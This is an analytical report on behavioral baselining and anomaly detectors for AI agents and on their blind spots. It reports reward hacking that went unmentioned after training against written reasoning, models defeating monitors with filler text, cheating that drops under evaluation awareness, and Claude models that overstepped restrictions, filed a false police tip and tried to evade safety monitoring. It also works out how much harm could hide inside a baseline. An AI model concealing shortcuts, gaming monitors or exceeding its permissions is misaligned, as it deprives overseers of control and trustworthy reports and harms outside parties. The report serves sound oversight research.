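Rimal also tested the detectors on attack types listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security risks. One type is tool misuse, in which an agent uses a tool in an unsafe or unintended way. On synthetic records of tool misuse, the AUC was about 0.52, barely better than chance. On 500 trajectories from a safety benchmark, it was between 0.81 and 0.94.

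Rimal concludes that the blind spot was an artifact of a circular method. Whoever creates synthetic records of an attack decides how the attack changes each feature, and that decision largely determines the result. Suppose the synthetic records of tool misuse have almost the same feature values as normal records, with a total variation distance of 0.02. No detector can then reach an AUC above 0.52, according to a bound proved by Sadasivan and colleagues. An AUC of 0.81 requires a distance of at least 0.38, and 0.94 requires at least 0.65. The benchmark trajectories must therefore have differed from normal much more than the synthetic ones did.

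Circularity can also make a detector look better than it is. If a researcher builds synthetic attacks on the assumption that an attack triples the number of files an agent opens, a detector that counts files will catch them easily. A high score on synthetic attacks is therefore as questionable as a low one.

The 500 trajectories that Rimal calls real data come from a benchmark built to test safety monitors, not from agents at work in a company. Each is a separate example of safe or unsafe conduct. A detector can learn from them what an unsafe run looks like, but they contain no long history of one agent that was unsafe all along.

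### TraceAegis and the usual order of tools

A baseline can also describe the order in which an agent uses its tools. The detector in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a baseline using only the log of the gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. It can therefore work when a company has no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis tells patients which clinic departments to visit. It looks up a list of symptom keywords, gets suitable departments from a triage tool, and fetches a checklist from each one. TraceAegis processes the agent's records in four steps.

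1. The software arranges the tools in levels, based on their order in past runs. The keyword tool comes first and the triage tool second. The 18 department tools share the third level, because the agent can call them in any order.
2. It splits each run into short units that follow these levels. A run that ends with orthopedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model summarizes the units as rules, for example that pain in the knee or arm leads to orthopedics.
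4. For each new run, the software checks whether its units have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules.

The second test agent files purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence of tools, either because the user asked for something outside the agent's job, such as searching for sensitive files, or because a tool's output contained malicious instructions. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. In one example, the triage tool sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

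Liu and colleagues do not state a false alarm rate, but it follows from their other figures. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. It must have raised about 299 alerts, of which 10 were false. The reported accuracy implies about 300 harmless test runs, so the false alarm rate was about 3%. The same calculation gives the other rates in this table:

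| Language model | Clinic: detection rate | Clinic: false alarm rate | Purchasing: detection rate | Purchasing: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97% | 9% | 93% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

When Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge the clinic runs without TraceAegis, it found only 78% of the abnormal ones, with about 5% false alarms. So the learned structure helped, although the result depends heavily on the model. In purchasing, abnormal runs were harder to catch when their sequence was familiar. TraceAegis found all 150 abnormal runs with an unfamiliar sequence, whichever model it used, but with Gemma it missed 86 of the 150 with a familiar one.

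Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. A red team hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one version of the attack, the agent wrote its report before it had finished testing the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences (94%). The researchers give no false alarm rate for this test.

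### Hijacked runs against clean ones

In every abnormal run that Liu and colleagues generated, the abnormal behavior began with a user's request or a tool's reply. The scores show that TraceAegis is good at detecting when such an event pushes an agent out of a clean workflow, but they don't measure how well it would detect an agent whose normal workflow is the problem.

Suppose the clinic agent has sent a copy of every patient's symptoms to an outside address since its first day. All 1,300 baseline runs would include the export, and TraceAegis would learn it as a normal step. If the agent skipped the export one day, TraceAegis might flag that run for containing an unfamiliar unit. More data would not remove the export from the baseline, because Liu and colleagues designed the software so that new runs can add relationships between tools but never invalidate old ones.

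TraceAegis writes its rules in ordinary language, so a person could still read them before the system goes into use and ask why a clinic agent exports symptoms. That person would be using an outside reference, their own idea of what the agent should do.

The test conditions were also easier than normal use, because attacks made up a large share of the runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a share of about 50% for TraceAegis. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, a detector with the same error rates as the best clinic result in the table would be correct in about 23% of its alerts, instead of 97%.

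*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* also tests simple detectors that ignore what an agent writes. One counts how often the agent calls each tool that appeared in training. If a run uses only new tools, every count is zero, so the detector cannot distinguish it from any other such run. A company that gives its agent new tools may therefore need a new baseline.

Run length is another possible shortcut. Harmless clinic runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, compared with 3.4 for abnormal runs with an unfamiliar sequence and 6.6 for abnormal runs with a familiar one. A detector that only counted calls might have caught some of the abnormal runs. Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models but not with a simple count, so it is unclear how much of its success required knowledge of the workflow.

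### A baseline that already contains failures

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared their detector with simple counts and deliberately put bad runs into the baseline. Their agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Most failures are omissions, in which the agent stops early and hands the customer to a human.

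The detector builds its baseline from successful runs only. At each step, it reads the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that represent the model's internal state just before the model acts. It measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its average in successful runs and combines these distances into one score for the step. The most unusual step determines the score for the whole run.

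On 660 runs, this detector reached an AUC of 0.787. Counting the agent's steps gave 0.716 and measuring the transcript's length gave 0.640, so a detector could achieve much of this result without looking at what the agent did. A detector that compared the text of each run with the text of successful runs reached only 0.551. It had scored 0.805 on earlier runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.547 when a different model played the customer and the agent's settings stayed the same. Its performance evidently depended on which model played the customer.

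Naagarajan and Streif then tested what happens when failed runs get into the baseline by mistake. They started with 21 successful runs and added up to nine failed ones, at which point failures made up 30% of the baseline. The activation detector's AUC barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The researchers explain that most steps in a failed run still look normal, so the failed runs hardly change the average activations.

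This is encouraging for a company that cannot be sure all its baseline runs are clean, but an agent misaligned from the start can fill the whole baseline with bad records. The next table uses a hypothetical measure that has a standard deviation of 1 among both honest and bad records and averages 2 higher among bad ones. It shows how far the average record of each kind lies from the baseline's mean, in units of the baseline's standard deviation.

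| Share of bad records in the baseline | Distance of bad records | Distance of honest records |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.0 |

When more than half of the baseline is bad, honest records are further from its mean than bad ones. A detector that measures distance above or below the mean, as Naagarajan and Streif's does, would then tend to flag the honest records. Well under half of the baseline in their experiment was bad. If one step in ten of a failed run is unusual, a baseline with 30% failed runs contains only about 3% unusual steps.

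The agents in this study also failed because the tasks were too hard for them, not because they were misaligned. Nobody had given them another goal. Naagarajan and Streif warn that detecting subtle harmful actions may require different signals.

### A simulated insider with a clean start

*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulates an organization of AI agents that post messages to shared channels. One agent is a mole instructed to steal information, and in some runs it is also told to be cautious and unremarkable. This extra instruction made no detectable difference to the mole's anomaly ranking, but the other agents suspected the mole less than they suspected a randomly chosen innocent colleague.

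Ferrel withheld the mole's instructions during the baseline period so that every agent would behave the same way. The simulation therefore did not test a mole that was disloyal from the first day. Like PRODIGAL's simulated insiders, the mole had a record that began with honest work. Ferrel cautions that communication is much more evenly spread in the simulation than in real company email, so the results may not carry over to a workplace.

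*TrajAD* (2026) also compares anomalous runs with normal ones. It reports that general-purpose language models struggle to tell them apart, and that a model trained for the task does better. Because the training data labels the anomalies, this approach does not require the monitored agent to have behaved honestly in the past, but someone must have anticipated the relevant kind of anomaly.

*Hodoscope* provides the best example of a method that found established misbehavior. The method compares groups of agents with one another, and it uncovered a flaw in the programming benchmark Commit0. The benchmark's files included their own revision history, and agents could recover the correct code from it instead of writing their own. This had inflated the scores of five models. The discovery did not depend on an earlier period of honest work by the agents.

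The shortcut might also have been hard to find by judging actions one at a time. When the researchers showed a language model a similar action from another benchmark, the model rated it not suspicious, since programmers routinely look at revision histories. But as with any peer baseline, the action would not have stood out if every group had used the shortcut equally often.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

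*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a 2026 survey, separates detectors that look for unusual signals in an agent's behavior from monitors that judge a run against its task or safety requirements. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, a product for companies that run agents on Google Cloud, combines the two. It was still in private preview in September 2026, so customers had to request access.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the product analyzes logs in three layers. In the first, statistical models and small machine learning models flag outlier sessions. The second, a reasoning layer, analyzes the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third analyzes individual tool calls and their settings.

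One example in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) is an agent that looks up a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its inventory tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalog. This might produce no error and break no explicit policy, but it is an unusual pattern of use.

The product compares agents with a policy. Google Cloud defines a rogue agent as one that abandons its declared role, bypasses safety guardrails or departs from its instructions, and an agent can do any of these on its first day. The search for outliers also requires a statistical baseline of normal activity, but Google Cloud does not specify whether that baseline comes from the agent's own past, from other agents or from general training data.

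The reasoning layer could detect that an agent is violating its instructions even if the agent has done so from the start, but it examines only sessions that the first layer has flagged as unusual. If the first layer flags 5% of sessions and the misaligned agent's sessions look no different from normal ones, the reasoning layer will examine only one in twenty of them.

That may be enough to catch steady misbehavior. If every session contains the violation, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 60 sessions reaches the reasoning layer. But if an agent misbehaves once in a thousand sessions and looks normal when it does, each violation has a 95% chance of getting past the first layer. Detection also depends on the reasoning layer recognizing the violation in the log, and Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false alarm rate.

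Google Cloud calls the product "near real-time" because the analysis runs separately to avoid slowing the agent down. An alert may therefore arrive after the agent has acted. PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* instead described the product as working in real time.

Google is also working on letting customers define anomalies for their own business. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says customers will be able to write detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules, and check their accuracy on past traffic. These checks would compare the agent's behavior with a standard set by the customer rather than with the agent's own past behavior, so running them on old logs could reveal misbehavior that had been going on since the agent's first day.

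### Security teams are still defining normal

Many companies have not yet defined normal behavior for their AI agents. In the November 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, nearly half of respondents called their baselining of AI agents not at all effective. Pogorelec reports that about 76% keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half keep them for AI agents.

Even so, about 72% thought their organizations would catch odd activity more easily in non-human identities, the accounts that software uses, than in people. Non-human identities include service accounts, which may only run the same backup every night, so confidence about them does not necessarily extend to agents that choose their own steps.

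About 43% of respondents also named AI agents as their organization's largest planned investment in behavioral monitoring over the next two years, and less than a third as many named the second most common choice. Abnormal AI sells behavioral monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that result. One security leader in healthcare described a problem that more spending may not solve even when the users are people. An authorized user may open the organization's systems several times in three months, stay away for up to a year, and then come back for an ordinary reason.

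## Google's 2026 training run: a warning sign faded while the behavior continued

Researchers who tested detectors on AI agents' records mostly used agents that had never trained against those detectors. At Google, however, training rewarded a model for avoiding a warning sign. Google had a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, and applied it by mistake to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. By the end of training, the model wrote much less about shortcuts but still took them.

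*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The accident happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

### What the figures measure

The shortcuts are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task without doing it as intended. A coding model might write a program that returns the answer the test expects without computing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

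The model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during training. This could mean that it took fewer shortcuts or that it wrote about them less. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, which suggests that it took more shortcuts. The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

We can roughly combine the last two results if we assume that the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did. Google did not report a count.

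| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted openly mentioned shortcuts would have recorded a drop of about 10%, and one that counted hacking-related terms a drop of 61%. Both would have shown an improvement even though the total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter and the number of unmentioned ones quadrupled. The share of shortcuts that the first monitor could catch would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

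Behavioral baselining might have done slightly better, because software can raise an alert when a measure falls as well as when it rises. But an analyst who saw fewer mentions of cheating after a penalty for cheating would have had good reason to think the penalty was working.

Google also did a similar run after hiding the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

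### Training that rewards looking normal

Robert Hanssen said he would probably have stopped his suspicious searches if he had known the FBI was monitoring them. Google's model could stop mentioning its shortcuts without having any information about a monitor. In this kind of training, software scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If two otherwise identical attempts use a shortcut and only the one that mentions it loses points, attempts that don't mention it become more common, whether or not the model intends to hide anything.

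Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes this incentive for agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose them when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose success is worth 1 point and detection costs 2. An agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts if it follows the rules and in 90% if it breaks them. Following the rules earns 0.5 points on average. Breaking them in a way that the monitor detects 80% of the time earns

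0.9 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.7,

but breaking them in a way that it detects 10% of the time earns

0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

Training therefore discourages the obvious violation and encourages the subtle one. In this example, any violation detected less than 20% of the time earns more reward on average than honest work. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

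*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows how little a good monitor score can then mean. Zhou and Tao trained a small language model on programming problems. Each had one test that the model could see and others that it could not, and the model could cheat by writing the visible test's answer into its program. Two of their monitors measured how early the model settled on its final answer, since a model that cheats this way has its answer ready from the start. These monitors cut the reasoning off partway, made the model answer at once, and checked whether the result matched its eventual answer. On records from a model that had not trained against them, they had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

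Zhou and Tao then subtracted points for high suspicion scores during training and ran each monitor three times, changing only the random seed. The median suspicion score ended at zero in all six runs, but the share of programs that cheated was 9% to 16% in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three. With one of the monitors, the run with the most cheating had a lower average suspicion score than the other two. The models in the high-cheating runs had learned to open with generic planning and filler text, so the software cut off the reasoning before the cheating began.

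These were short runs with one small model, under settings where reward hacking is common, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But the experiment shows that a detector's AUC on old records can be a poor guide to how well it performs once a model has trained against it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that monitors useful early in training may later fail to detect reward hacking.

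Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to the penalty. When the monitor detects a hack, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can prevent both the hacks the monitor caught and those it missed, but the researchers have tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

All of this happens before a company that uses the model records its first baseline. If Google's small model had gone into service, its customers' first baselines would have described a model that already left more than a third of its shortcuts unmentioned, and later records would have shown no change. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning). It warns that if developers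 use the affected models to start off the reasoning of future ones, the future models could partly inherit the obscured reasoning.

### Models that reason about their monitor

A model can also adapt by working out what a monitor will see. In an example OpenAI published, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, wondered whether anyone could know, and decided "they will see I executed code." It then followed the instruction. Monitoring worked here, but the reasoning suggests the model might have used code if it had believed nobody could see it.

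To adapt in this way, a model must know or guess how the monitoring works and act on that without being detected. This still looked difficult in August 2025, when METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, described an experiment in which models had to solve a hard science problem while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Two of Google's Gemini models could not fool the monitor without losing significant accuracy. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make AI models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

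Some models also change their behavior when they learn that someone is watching. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. In a small, tentative test described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the models that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

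A baseline recorded during an announced test could therefore make the agent look much better behaved than it is. But the agent's later work would then differ from the baseline, and the detector could notice the difference. If the records captured the cheating, the total variation distance between announced and unannounced runs of Fable 5.2 would be at least 0.27.

The two ways of adapting can combine. Baum argues that an agent that can tell safety training from ordinary task training may learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. The agent doesn't have to plan this, but its behavior would look much like that of a spy who behaves well during inspections.

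### How much harm fits inside the baseline

Even an agent that knows the baseline perfectly has to give something up to stay within it. The limit on detecting a single action, which is the total variation distance between normal and bad behavior, extends to long records. If each independent action differs from normal by at most e, then over n actions

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ n × e.

This is because a record of n normal actions can be turned into the bad agent's record by replacing one action at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most e, so n replacements change it by at most n × e.

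With e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the limit is 0.1, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 11% of such agents, whatever scoring method it uses. With 10,000 actions, the limit reaches 1, so it no longer restricts how many the detector could catch. An agent that runs longer must stay closer to normal on each action to remain equally hard to detect.

The harm this allows depends on what the harmful actions look like in the records. The next table shows roughly how many such actions an agent can take, on average, while keeping the best detector's advantage at 0.1. The middle column is for a monitor that is given the exact normal rate.

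| Actions in the record | Harmful actions of a kind that never occurs in normal work | Extra harmful actions of a kind that makes up 10% of normal work | Harmful actions that look identical to harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.4 | No limit |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 7.5 | No limit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 75 | No limit |

If the harmful action never occurs in normal work, the allowance stays at 0.1 however long the agent runs, so about one agent in ten could do it once. Across 1,000 copies of the agent, that would be about a hundred such actions, which a company would almost certainly notice if it pooled the copies' records. Harmful actions of a kind common in normal work are easier to hide, because chance variation in the normal count grows with the square root of the number of actions, but 75 in a million is still a very small share.

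These limits apply to the number of actions, not the damage they cause, and a single action can delete a database. Like the limit for one action, they don't restrict harm that leaves the same record as harmless work.

### Secret features and separate records

Defenders of baselining can reply that an agent cannot imitate a baseline it has no way to learn. Training shapes only what the score depends on, and a model can reason only about monitoring that it knows of or can guess. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warned in 2024 that an agent may optimize against a monitoring system if information about it leaks. A company could therefore choose not to disclose some of the features it monitors and keep its monitoring records out of model training.

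The evidence gives this reply some support. Mentions of hacking held steady in Google's comparison run, where the reasoning was no longer visible. In Zhou and Tao's experiment, tests that the model never saw separated the runs with little cheating from those with a lot, which the monitors used in training had failed to do. Fable 5.2 behaved differently when it was told about the benchmark, which also suggests that unannounced checks reveal more than announced ones. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, a 2026 study of whether models notice that their reasoning is being monitored, found that more episodes did not noticeably raise their awareness, so a model may not discover a monitor just by working under it for longer.

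Other findings suggest that secrecy is only a partial defense. Zhou and Tao cite earlier experiments in which models that had learned to evade one monitor of their internal activity also evaded monitors they had never trained against. They also cite research in which models learned to obscure their reasoning even when training supervised only their outputs, and the effect carried over to other tasks. So keeping the reasoning out of the score, as Google does, may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

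Models may also treat a situation as a test without being told it is one. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

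None of these experiments tested a secret baseline on agents working in a company. Secrecy also wouldn't help if the hidden feature were compared only with the agent's own past behavior. Zhou and Tao's hidden tests worked because they checked whether each program was correct rather than whether it was unusual.

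## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: working around restrictions in ordinary use

Zhou and Tao's model cheated on programming problems in a small experiment. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its much larger Claude models had also worked around restrictions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes examples from the company's tests and its own use of the models.

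Anthropic sorts the examples into four categories: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their tool for fetching web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this "persistence," meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction when it should stop.

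*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic found the cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It left out names and many details, partly at the request of the organizations involved. A collection of examples like this can show that the behavior occurs, but not how often.

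Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could monitor and control its agents. Sizov adds that, by Anthropic's account, alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

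### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled out the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

The police learned of this from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to the police, so no detective seems to have spent time on it. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." In a statement quoted by Fortune, it said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

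Behavioral baselining would probably have had trouble catching this case. Filling out forms was presumably a normal part of the job, so the number of forms submitted would have looked ordinary compared with the model's earlier work and with the work of other copies given the same assignment. Alerts for sites the model had never visited would have been nearly constant, because the pages were random and nearly every site was new.

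A fixed rule against submitting anything to the police could have caught the tip, if somebody had thought of it beforehand and the software could recognize a police form.

The long delay may also have had a simpler cause. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. Transcripts odd enough to notice could therefore have gone unread, as the records of Robert Hanssen's searches did.

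### A habit that appears when a task is blocked

If Claude often works around restrictions, its earlier records contain examples, and a baseline built from those records counts them as normal. If it does so only in rare settings, a baseline might at least flag the setting. The published evidence gives some support to both possibilities.

Several findings suggest that this behavior is habitual. Anthropic wrote in August that agents will often look for other ways to finish a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible. It traced the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, both of which it had already described in earlier models. The incidents involved different models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and Claude Mythos 5 later in the year. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가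 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, emphasizes that the October examples arose in everyday work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling out forms.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

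These two rates are further apart on paper than they may be in reality, because one counts responses and the other counts whole runs. If each run consisted of 500 responses, and each of the nine bad runs contained one bad response, the share of bad responses would be

9 / (43 × 500) ≈ 0.04%.

The models and tasks differed too, and the lower figure includes only what the monitoring caught.

The incidents are best read as a standing tendency that appears mainly when something blocks a task or the task's limits are unclear. Both situations are common outside the laboratory. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures, but ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

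This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on a baseline. An agent performs 10,000 tasks a month and runs into a restriction in 1% of them. It works around the restriction one time in five and otherwise stops. The company then gives it a new assignment in which restrictions are ten times as common.

| | Ordinary month | Month after the new assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
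| Blocked tasks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workarounds | 20 | 200 |
| Workarounds per blocked task | 20% | 20% |

Every ordinary month contains about 20 workarounds, so comparing the agent's behavior from month to month, or with that of copies of the same model, reveals nothing. The new assignment could set off an alert because blocked tasks become much more common, but an analyst would find a good explanation for the change, as with Ana Montes's moves between desks.

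Scoring individual tasks could work better. Blocked tasks make up only 1% of the tasks in an ordinary month, so a detector might rank all 100 of them as unusual. An analyst who read those 100 would find the 20 workarounds, which is a good yield, but only if the analyst had a rule for what the agent should do when it is blocked.

A company that suspects such a tendency can measure it directly by giving the agent tasks that it cannot complete within the rules. An agent that works around one restriction in five has about a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 20 such tests, if it doesn't recognize them as tests. The tests compare the agent's behavior with an outside reference rather than with its own past behavior, so they work just as well if the tendency has existed since training.

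### Overreach without a hidden goal

An agent that exceeds its permissions is misaligned in Pistillo and colleagues' sense, because its developers did not intend the behavior. But these models went too far in pursuing their assigned tasks, unlike Montes, a spy who did her job well while secretly serving another government.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports this distinction for the four most serious cases Anthropic had found in its own records. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. They kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except in some cases when they tried to end it. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence.

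But the mistake about the simulation does not explain everything. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. The lack of concealment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because searching transcripts is most likely to find cases that left obvious traces.

Anthropic hypothesizes that the overreach began with flawed training tasks. Some of these tasks can be solved by cheating, and some only by cheating, so training rewards models for getting around obstacles. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

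To test the explanation, researchers trained a large model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attacked simulated outside systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. So an agent can evade a monitor without having a hidden goal. A tendency formed in training will also already be in a customer's first baseline. Anthropic does not think flawed training tasks are the only cause.

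### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic assesses such dangers in a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the August 2026 edition.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, unknown misalignment throughout a new model's behavior unlikely. This argument has the same weakness as a peer baseline, since earlier models are reassuring only if they did not have the same undetected problem. Anthropic also relies on other evidence, including its training methods and direct assessments of the new models.

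In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

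Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge Anthropic's account of its monitoring but could not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its feedback led to minor changes but none to the conclusions. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

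METR had much more access, including extensive private data, when it examined another part of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This finding concerns a different danger, so it doesn't settle whether more access would have changed the October conclusions.

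### How much silence from a monitor proves

A monitor that raises no alerts is good evidence of alignment only if it would probably have raised one about a misaligned agent. To put numbers on this, assume a 10% chance that an agent is misaligned and a monitor that raises false alarms about 1% of harmless agents. If the monitor stays quiet, the odds of misalignment change by a factor of

(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate).

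| Monitor | Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Strong monitor | 90% | 1.1% |
| Weak monitor | 5% | 9.6% |
| Own-history baseline, with an agent that has always misbehaved steadily | 1% | 10% |
| Equal chance that the monitor is the strong one or the useless one | 90% or 1% | 5.8% |

The last row is closest to METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. More quiet periods help very little in that case. Even after ten, with a fresh chance of detection in each, the probability would only fall to about 5.3%. By then a strong monitor would almost certainly have caught a misaligned agent, so the remaining probability reflects the possibility that the monitor doesn't work.

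Anthropic's records show this possibility is realistic. The August report disclosed that a classifier meant to catch chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The company's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and discovered them only while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth, seven-month-old incident.

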